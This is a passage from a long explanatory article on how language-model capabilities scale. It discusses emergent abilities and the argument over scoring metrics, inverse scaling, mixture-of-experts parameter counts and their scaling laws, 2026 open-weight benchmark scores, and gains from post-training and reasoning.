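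For MMLU, the three thresholds differ fourfold in parameters but less than twofold in compute, although they cover different sets of subjects. Wei and colleagues stress that the threshold for an ability is not fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near chance, but a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model trained with less compute scored above chance. Better data or a better design can therefore make an ability appear in a smaller model.

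Chance-level scores are weak evidence of whether larger models will succeed or fail. With one example in the prompt, all eight GPT-3 models scored between 48.6% and 50.3% on WiC, where guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later got above-chance scores from PaLM, which, like GPT-3, reads in one direction. But on dozens of BIG-bench tasks, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

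### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how people score the tests. They distinguish between a model's ability to predict each token, which improves steadily, and its score on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>10</sup>.

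| Chance of getting each token right | Average tokens right out of ten | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the second row and the third, the model gets 1.5 more tokens right on average, and its exact-match score rises from 11% to 60%. The effect is stronger for longer answers. This fits the GPT-3 table, where scores on longer numbers begin to rise sharply at larger model sizes, though longer sums are also harder in other ways.

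An ability can also seem to appear suddenly on tests that don't require long answers. Zhao describes a test as measuring how often a continuous score exceeds a pass mark. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, the smallest model's average is three standard deviations below the pass mark, and each tenfold increase in model size raises the average by one standard deviation. Five models, each ten times larger than the last, would then have pass rates of 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. Mixing easy and hard questions in one test can also produce an apparent threshold.

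Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right. The improvement then looked gradual, with models getting an increasingly correct sequence of digits as their parameter counts grew (Quanta Magazine, 2024). They also found that most of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench came from two scoring rules, exact match and a right-or-wrong mark on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage of sudden jumps exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

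Partial credit has its own problems. The sum of 556 and 497 is 1,053. Scoring each digit separately gives 1,054 and 9,053 the same credit, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000. A model can also earn credit by learning that such sums often have four digits and start with 1, without learning to add. For many purposes, such as paying an invoice, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one because the whole number has to be right.

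The metric explanation suggests that extrapolating the loss on an answer would forecast better than extrapolating the score, and OpenAI's published scores allow a rough test. The loss is −ln Q, where Q is the chance of getting the whole answer right. On three-digit addition, it falls from 6.5 nats at 125 million parameters to 4.7 at 6.7 billion, 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 175 billion. A power law fitted to the seven smaller models predicts a score of about 10% for GPT-3, compared with the straight line's 7.5% and the actual 80%. Undoing the all-or-nothing scoring would therefore not have been enough to forecast GPT-3's score, although the calculation treats all the sums as equally hard and so can't rule out steady progress on each one.

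### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Wei and colleagues had considered a year earlier whether the metrics explain the sudden jumps. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were near chance. A developer can therefore use the loss to detect progress that doesn't appear in the scores. However, the falling loss did not show at what scale the scores would begin to rise. They also pointed out that a lack of partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because abilities also emerge on classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers.

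Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for a threshold in a model's loss instead of its size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. On eight of these, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats and then climbed gradually.

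Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time performed about as well as a large model trained briefly when both had the same loss. Du and colleagues also rescored the two exam tests using the probability the model gave to the right option, which is a continuous measure, and still found the threshold.

Their other continuous measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead spreads the probability evenly, the score falls to 0.75, although the model is no better at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues therefore warn that a falling Brier score above the threshold does not always mean that the model is getting better at the task.

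A threshold in loss also explains why an ability can appear at such different parameter counts. By Hoffmann's printed formula, a model with about 13 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has the same loss as GPT-3, with a third of the compute. Du and colleagues note that the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. They attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

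The study also included 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion training tokens. All of them scored close to chance on the four hard tests, so a forecaster couldn't have known from these results that scores would rise once loss fell below 2.2 nats. Once a threshold is known, forecasters can use a scaling law for loss to estimate which larger models will cross it. But the 2.2 figure is specific to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, so it can't be applied to GPT-3.

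Evidence of real jumps has kept growing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. It does not settle which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

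### Tokens, prompts and chance

Branwen's complaint that tokens lowered GPT-3's scores applies especially to arithmetic and word puzzles. A tokenizer might split 1234 into 12 and 34 but 1235 into 123 and 5, so digits with the same place value don't line up. For the word tasks, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a token covers about 0.7 words on average, so a model has to learn which letters each token contains before it can rearrange them. PaLM splits numbers into single digits, which Wei and colleagues list among the possible reasons its 62-billion-parameter version beat larger models.

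All eight GPT-3 models used the same tokenizer, so the way it splits numbers can't by itself explain why the largest model could add and the smaller ones couldn't. But that splitting could have raised the size a model needed to learn addition. Scores from small models with one tokenizer may therefore mispredict the size at which models with a different tokenizer learn to add.

The prompt can also change the model size at which the jump appears. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with no examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty. A forecaster would see a steep rise at 13 billion parameters with one example and a much smaller rise with none. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), an overview of the debate, quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory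 and knowledge of language. On that view, the scores partly measure how well a model uses examples, so anyone comparing small models should test them with several kinds of prompt.

Chance in training is another possible cause. Every training run starts from random parameter values, and two models of the same size can end up with different abilities. If, for example, 20% of models learned addition at 1 billion parameters, 50% at 10 billion and 80% at 100 billion, the average over many runs would rise steadily. But a developer who trained one model of each size would have a 32% chance of seeing only the largest learn to add, which would look like a sudden jump.

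The GPT-3 table has only one model at each size, so it can't show how much of the pattern is due to chance. Retraining the small models with different random seeds would help, though few developers could afford to do the same for the largest. Chance is unlikely to explain every jump, because in the four-digit addition experiment by Caballero's team, performance began to improve abruptly even though each point was an average over many runs.

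### Forecasting a jump

A model can score zero on a test and still have a small chance of solving each problem. OpenAI used 2,000 problems for each arithmetic task, so a model that solves one problem in 100,000 would nearly always score zero, as would a model that can't solve any. Patel and colleagues describe PassUntil, a method published by Hu and colleagues in 2024 that can distinguish the two. It lets a model keep trying a problem until it succeeds and uses the number of attempts to estimate its chance of success. Researchers can then measure a trend across small models and extend it to larger ones. OpenAI did something similar when it forecast GPT-4's programming scores from problems that every smaller model had solved at least once.

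The method works best on open-ended problems, since a model can pass a multiple-choice question by guessing. It also takes a lot of compute when successes are rare, because a model with a success rate of 0.01% needs 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once. And if the success rate starts rising faster as models grow, as GPT-3's did on three-digit addition, precise measurements of small models won't reveal at what size that will happen.

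In 2024, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than prompting does, and fine-tuning on more examples lowers the threshold further. The researchers measured this shift for different amounts of data and used it to estimate the threshold for models given only a few examples in the prompt. In some cases, they could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times the compute. Four times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model would train a model with only about 52 billion parameters on the same text, less than a third the size of the 175-billion-parameter model.

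Later work has mostly tried to identify which small-scale measurements are reliable. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares benchmarks by the size of the differences between models relative to random variation in the scores, and observes that some benchmarks rise above chance only with large compute budgets. Patel and colleagues also mention rBridge, a 2026 method that scores small models by their loss on a stronger model's written reasoning, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the task. These methods can help a developer choose between training recipes before a small model can do the task. Choosing the better recipe is easier than predicting the size at which an ability will appear, and that size can't be predicted from a broken scaling law if the break is sharp and lies well beyond the data.

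### Tasks that get worse with size

Scores on some tasks fall as models grow, which is called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest McKenzie and colleagues ran to find examples. Participants submitted a set of test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for the best entry.

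In hindsight neglect, one of the winning tasks, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision. For example, a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and he wins. It was still a bad decision, because such a bet loses $89 on average. In all the solved examples in the prompt, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model can learn the wrong rule that a bet was good if it won.

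On Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The GPT-4 Technical Report presents this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models guess, larger ones pick up a misleading pattern in the prompt's examples, and still larger ones work out the odds.

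Models other than GPT-4 have shown the same pattern. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven of the prize's tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters. Performance on six tasks fell as the models grew, then rose again in the largest ones. With one worked example in the prompt, performance became U-shaped or flat on every task that had shown inverse scaling.

GPT-3's results contain a smaller example of the same sensitivity to the prompt. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the zero-shot score falls from 66.2% at 13 billion parameters to 60.5% at 175 billion. With one example in the prompt, the trend reverses, and the score rises from 69.0% to 76.7% over the same range. Someone extrapolating from the zero-shot scores alone would have expected a larger model to do even worse.

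## Why did parameter counts stop tracking the best models?

For two years after GPT-3, developers kept building larger models and publishing their parameter counts. Google was the first to pass a trillion, in January 2021, when *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021) presented a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence followed with WuDao 2.0, at 1.75 trillion. But even then, smaller models, with at most hundreds of billions of parameters, still led the language leaderboards, according to *Trillions of Parameters*, a review of 2021 by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

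| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Published |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| WuDao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Published |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | Published |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | Published |
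| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Estimate |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 200 billion | Estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 400 billion | Estimate |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Published |

The news site The Decoder notes that GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI did not disclose. A month after its release, Sam Altman compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end. Most developers of leading closed models now keep parameter counts secret, so the later figures for OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates.

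These estimates come from Erdil (2024), *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for Epoch AI. He inferred the models' sizes from their prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil compared these figures with a model of the cost of running GPT-4 and smaller versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that this result could easily be off by a factor of two. His estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a rougher guess, based on a speed of about 60 tokens per second and a price of $15 per million output tokens.

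### How a mixture-of-experts model uses its parameters

Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion parameters can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 175 billion, because GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token and Switch Transformer uses only a small part of them. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time and typically holds a large share of the layer's parameters. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, explains that a mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many blocks, called experts. A small network called the router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so different tokens may go to different experts. The layer then combines the outputs of the chosen experts.

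A model of this kind therefore has two sizes. If A is the number of parameters that every token uses, E the number in the experts that one token uses, n the number of experts in a layer and k the number that the router picks, then

active parameters = A + E

total parameters = A + (n / k) × E

The sizes of a series of small models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) make this easy to see. In these models, A is about 71 million and E is about 11 million.

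| Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | | 81.8 million | 81.8 million |
| 8 | 4 | 81.8 million | 92.7 million |
| 64 | 4 | 81.8 million | 244.4 million |
| 256 | 4 | 81.8 million | 764.6 million |

All four models trained on 1.6 billion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so all four took about the same compute, although the last has nine times as many total parameters as the first.

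Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a much larger example. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot gave no active parameter count when it announced the model, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion, which is 16/896 of the model's 2.8 trillion total. The count now listed is 104 billion. By the formulas above, about 55 billion of the model's parameters therefore lie outside the routed experts, in parts that every token uses.

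The extra parameters do help. Fedus and Zoph report that their trillion-parameter models trained four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters. That speedup is valuable, but it took about 145 times as many parameters. Extrapolating GPT-3's curve to 1.6 trillion parameters would have predicted a much larger improvement.

### What replaces N in the scaling laws

Researchers have had to rewrite the scaling laws for such models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) starts from a formula that Abnar and colleagues had studied a year earlier:

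L = e + a / N<sup>α</sup> + b / D<sup>β</sup> + c / (1 − S)<sup>λ</sup> + j / ((1 − S)<sup>δ</sup> N<sup>γ</sup>)

N is now the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the sparsity. Sparsity is zero for a dense model and approaches 1 as the model uses a smaller fraction of its parameters on each token. The first three terms have the same form as Hoffmann's law. The fourth lets the loss depend on sparsity, and the last lets the effect of model size depend on sparsity too.

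At each of the five compute budgets in that study, making the model sparser raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss. The best N therefore depends on both the compute budget and how sparse the developer is willing to make the model, whereas in Hoffmann's law it depended only on the compute budget.

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compares the two counts as predictors. Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in performance across its models, and active parameters alone explained 64%. Adding sparsity to the total raised the figure to 98%. The fitted law makes the loss proportional to

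N<sup>−0.052</sup> × s<sup>0.018</sup> × n<sup>0.005</sup>

where N is again the total, n is the number of experts and s is a measure of sparsity that rises as the router picks a smaller share of them. Ten times as many parameters, with the same sparsity and number of experts, lower the loss by 11%. If the developer gets the extra parameters by adding ten times as many experts and the router still picks the same number, s and n also rise tenfold, and the loss falls by only about 6.5%.

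In this law greater sparsity raises the loss, which is consistent with the previous result because the two studies hold different things constant. This law fixes the total number of parameters, so a sparser model does less computation per token and predicts worse. When total compute is fixed instead, a developer can use the computation saved on each token to train a model with more parameters or to train on more text, and the model predicts better.

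Other scaling laws use even more variables. The one in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) has five, including the amount of data and the total and active parameter counts. Under this law, the best number of active experts is about seven. The law's predictions held for models with up to 9 billion total parameters. Kimi K3 has about 310 times as many, so applying the law to it would mean extrapolating as far as applying Hoffmann's formula to Hinton's 4.398 trillion parameters.

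These laws also predict loss, but adding experts improves some abilities more than others. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work by Jelassi and colleagues in which extra experts improved memorisation more than reasoning. In its own experiments, reasoning performance did not consistently rise or fall as models became sparser. Two models with the same loss could therefore be good at different things.

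### Open-weight models in 2026

Many developers, most of them Chinese, still publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, so both counts are known. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

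The company revises the index often, and scores from different versions can't be compared. Kimi K3 scored 57 when it came out in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* lists it at 44 on a later version. The scores below are all from version 5.0.1. Most come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of its comparison of open-weight models. The DeepSeek V4 Pro score comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*, its Japanese page on that model. The scores include Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of Kimi K3, the model of the same size that it replaced.

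| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
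| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 23 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

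Every model in the table uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020. Kimi K3.1 Pro has sixteen times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses only about 60% as many per token.

The largest model has the highest score and the second-smallest has the lowest, so size has some relevance. The score's correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count is 0.64 for total parameters and 0.59 for active parameters, but without Kimi K3.1 Pro these figures fall to 0.51 and 0.25. Among the nine models with between 375 billion and 1.6 trillion total parameters, the correlation with total size is only 0.17, and the largest of the nine, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores lower than six of the others.

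Twelve models are too few to separate the effect of size from everything else that differs between them. The developers used different training text, different post-training and different amounts of compute, and some models are several months newer than others. Raschka (2026) makes the same point about the index and adds that one cannot tell from a score difference which design choice caused it. The list also includes only prominent models, and a large model that turned out badly may never have been released.

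Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has about a third of V4 Pro's parameters and scores ten points more. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses a different scale, the Progress Index, and includes two Alibaba models that differ more in size. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 180 billion total parameters and 6 billion active, scores 320. The largest Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active, scores 318.

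How surprising a result looks can also depend on whether you count a model's total parameters or only those it uses on each token. When Qwen3.8 27B appeared in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing" because it was only one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro on the index of the time. DeepSeek's model has about 60 times as many parameters in total. But Qwen3.8 27B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters on each token, and DeepSeek's model uses less than twice as many.

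The prices and speeds of these open models provide a rough check on Erdil's method for estimating the sizes of closed ones. Beam 1.0 produces 257 tokens per second and costs $0.23 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. Qwen3.8 27B produces 47 tokens per second and costs $0.47. Speed and price alone would suggest that Beam 1.0 is the smaller model, but it has about nineteen times as many parameters. Erdil mostly compared models from the same company, which removes some of the differences in margins and engineering. Sparsity can still make such estimates wrong, because a company may have lowered its price by reducing the number of active parameters while keeping the total about the same.

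### Smaller models, trained for longer

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws leave out the cost of running a model after training. Training is a one-time expense, but the developer pays for about two operations per active parameter every time the model generates a token. Erdil argues that demand grew so quickly after ChatGPT and GPT-4 that serving models became a major expense, and that developers responded by training smaller models on more text.

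The corrected Chinchilla formula gives the extra training a smaller dense model would need to match Chinchilla's loss. The first row is Chinchilla itself.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Operations per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 140 billion |
| 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 70 billion |
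| 17.5 billion | 30 trillion | 1,700 | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 35 billion |
| 10 billion | No amount is enough | | | 20 billion |

Halving Chinchilla's size while matching its loss raises the training compute by 30% and halves the compute needed to generate each token. The extra training takes 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and each generated token saves 70 billion, so the smaller model uses less compute overall after generating about 2.6 trillion tokens, which a popular service can reach. Halving the size again takes five times Chinchilla's training compute and saves compute overall only after about 24 trillion tokens. Below roughly 11 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's reducible loss, so no amount of additional training text can match Chinchilla's performance.

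Developers have greatly increased the amount of training data they use per parameter. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, and its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, or 214 per parameter. Training compute rose more than sevenfold, while the parameter count stayed the same.

Erdil gives several other reasons why models shrank. Developers moved from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's, which favoured smaller models trained on more text, but a change like that happens only once. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, and Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both made this way. Synthetic data, text that models generate for later models to train on, gives developers another use for compute besides adding parameters.

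A mixture-of-experts design reduces the operations per token but not the memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters fills 2.8 terabytes, or 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, whichever experts the router picks. The extra parameters may also be a disadvantage when text is scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data.

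### Gains without added parameters

InstructGPT was an early example of language models improving without gaining parameters. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3 models on answers that people had written. Raters then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the GPT-3 models to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

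Raters preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger. Tuning even the largest model took about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The prompts were mostly requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so it often continued a request instead of answering it. Tuning fixed that at every size, so raters' preference for the small tuned model doesn't mean that it contained more knowledge. Among the tuned models, raters still preferred the larger ones.

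Developers now make large gains without making their models larger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning its predecessor, without changing the architecture. When DeepSeek updated V4 Flash in July 2026, the model stayed at 284 billion parameters, but its rating on realistic work tasks rose from 1,189 to 1,559, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). These ratings come from pairwise comparisons, and on the usual scale a model with a 370-point lead would be expected to win about 89% of them.

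Pre-training has also become more efficient. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, a difference that becomes large when compounded over several years.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
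|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 180 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 4,100 times |

At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a 180-fold reduction in compute allows a model about 13 times smaller, with a full range of about 4 to 64 times smaller.

Moonshot AI's own figure falls inside the range. In launch material reported by DeepLearning.AI, the company said that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, which appeared about a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues question what such averages mean. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they tested individual innovations on small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the historical progress to changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If they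 are right, a rate measured on large models overstates how quickly small ones have improved.

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU exam questions. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 45.4% for a model with 0.49 billion parameters, about 1/360 as many as GPT-3. It is one of the smallest models to pass GPT-3's score. Alibaba trained it on 12 trillion tokens, or about 24,500 per parameter, using roughly a ninth of GPT-3's training compute.

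The corrected Chinchilla formula gives this small model a loss of 2.31 nats and GPT-3 a loss of 2.01, so by that measure the small model should be clearly worse. Its advantage on MMLU must come from something the formula leaves out. The most likely cause is the choice of training text, since developers now favour educational material and add example questions and answers. Some of the exam questions may also be in the training text, because MMLU came out after GPT-3 and has been on the web since. The small model's MMLU score does not show that it equals GPT-3 on other tasks.

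### More computation per answer

A model can also do better by using more computation on each question. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token they write adds computation. DeepSeek V4 Pro can run with or without this reasoning, so its scores on Intelligence Index 5.0.1 show the effect of reasoning while the parameters stay the same.

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
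| No reasoning | 13 |
| High effort | 21 |
| Maximum effort | 23 |

The ten-point difference is as large as the one between V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash. On an earlier version of the index, V4 Pro wrote about 55,000 tokens per task at maximum effort, including 38,000 of reasoning, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)*. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so that comes to about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per task. GPT-3 has more than three times as many active parameters, but it needed only about 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations for a ten-token answer, about 1,500 times fewer. The scores in GPT-3's published graphs came mostly from short answers like that, so extending those graphs can't show how much a model gains from writing tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

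Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Computation at answer time may not account for all of the difference, since reasoning models also get much more post-training.

Reasoning also changed how OpenAI trained its models. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Until then, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation.

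According to Epoch AI, developers used to spend about a hundredth as much on post-training as on pre-training. The new reasoning methods made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a developer could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimate rests on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

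Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training takes specially prepared data and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. The estimates cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

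### The case that size still helps

Making a model larger still improves it if the developer keeps the training recipe the same. Meta's Llama 3 paper offers a good public comparison, since the company trained three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens each and tuned them in much the same way.

| Parameters | MMLU (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| 70 billion | 83.6 | 46.7 |
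| 405 billion | 87.3 | 51.1 |

As with the GPT-3 family, the table can't separate the effect of size from that of compute. It does show that better data and tuning improve performance at every model size, and that larger models still outperform smaller ones.

Of a model's capabilities, factual knowledge seems to depend most directly on size. When DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, the model became less likely to invent an answer, but the share of factual questions it answered correctly stayed at 37%. Artificial Analysis considers this consistent with the model's unchanged size. Size may limit how many facts a model can store. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found that a model could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if it had seen each fact often enough. At that rate, a model with 27 billion parameters can hold about 7 gigabytes of facts and one with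 2.8 trillion can hold about 700 gigabytes, although a mixture of experts stores somewhat less per parameter. Jelassi's finding that extra experts mainly help memorisation also suggests that factual knowledge depends on size.

The best open models have also tended to be very large. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that the top three in April 2026 all had at least a trillion parameters. On the current index, the largest model leads by 13 points. Many of the small models that come close may have gained part of their ability through distillation from larger ones. If so, a small model's score is weak evidence that developers could do without the large one.

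Many people took GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception in February 2025 as proof that scaling had ended. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that scaling had not ended and that pre-training was only on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

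Limited chip supply also contributed. The next hundredfold step would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and You estimates that a run of that size would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The lack of such a model in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how good it would have been. xAI's Grok 4 is harder to reconcile with the view that scale improves models, because it had an exceptionally large pre-training run yet did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame a weaker training recipe, which would mean that the models differed in more than scale.

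Erdil expected the shrinking to stop. In December 2024 he gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, though companies have disclosed too little to show whether he was right. He reasons that a larger model makes better use of a large amount of computation when answering, because a small one becomes incoherent over long stretches of reasoning or misses complex patterns, however many tokens it generates. But he also thought that what customers will pay limits a model's size. He estimated that developers could already serve a model with 100 trillion parameters at about $3,000 per million output tokens, while Moonshot AI charged $15 for Kimi K3. At $3,000, the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person for many tasks, and Erdil guesses that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would outperform it by reasoning for longer.

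## What do forecasters extrapolate instead of parameter count?

The closest substitute for parameter count is training compute, which reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Forecasters have since moved to measures that depend less on how a developer built the model, such as its scores on other tests, its release date, an index of many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks it can complete.

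### Training compute

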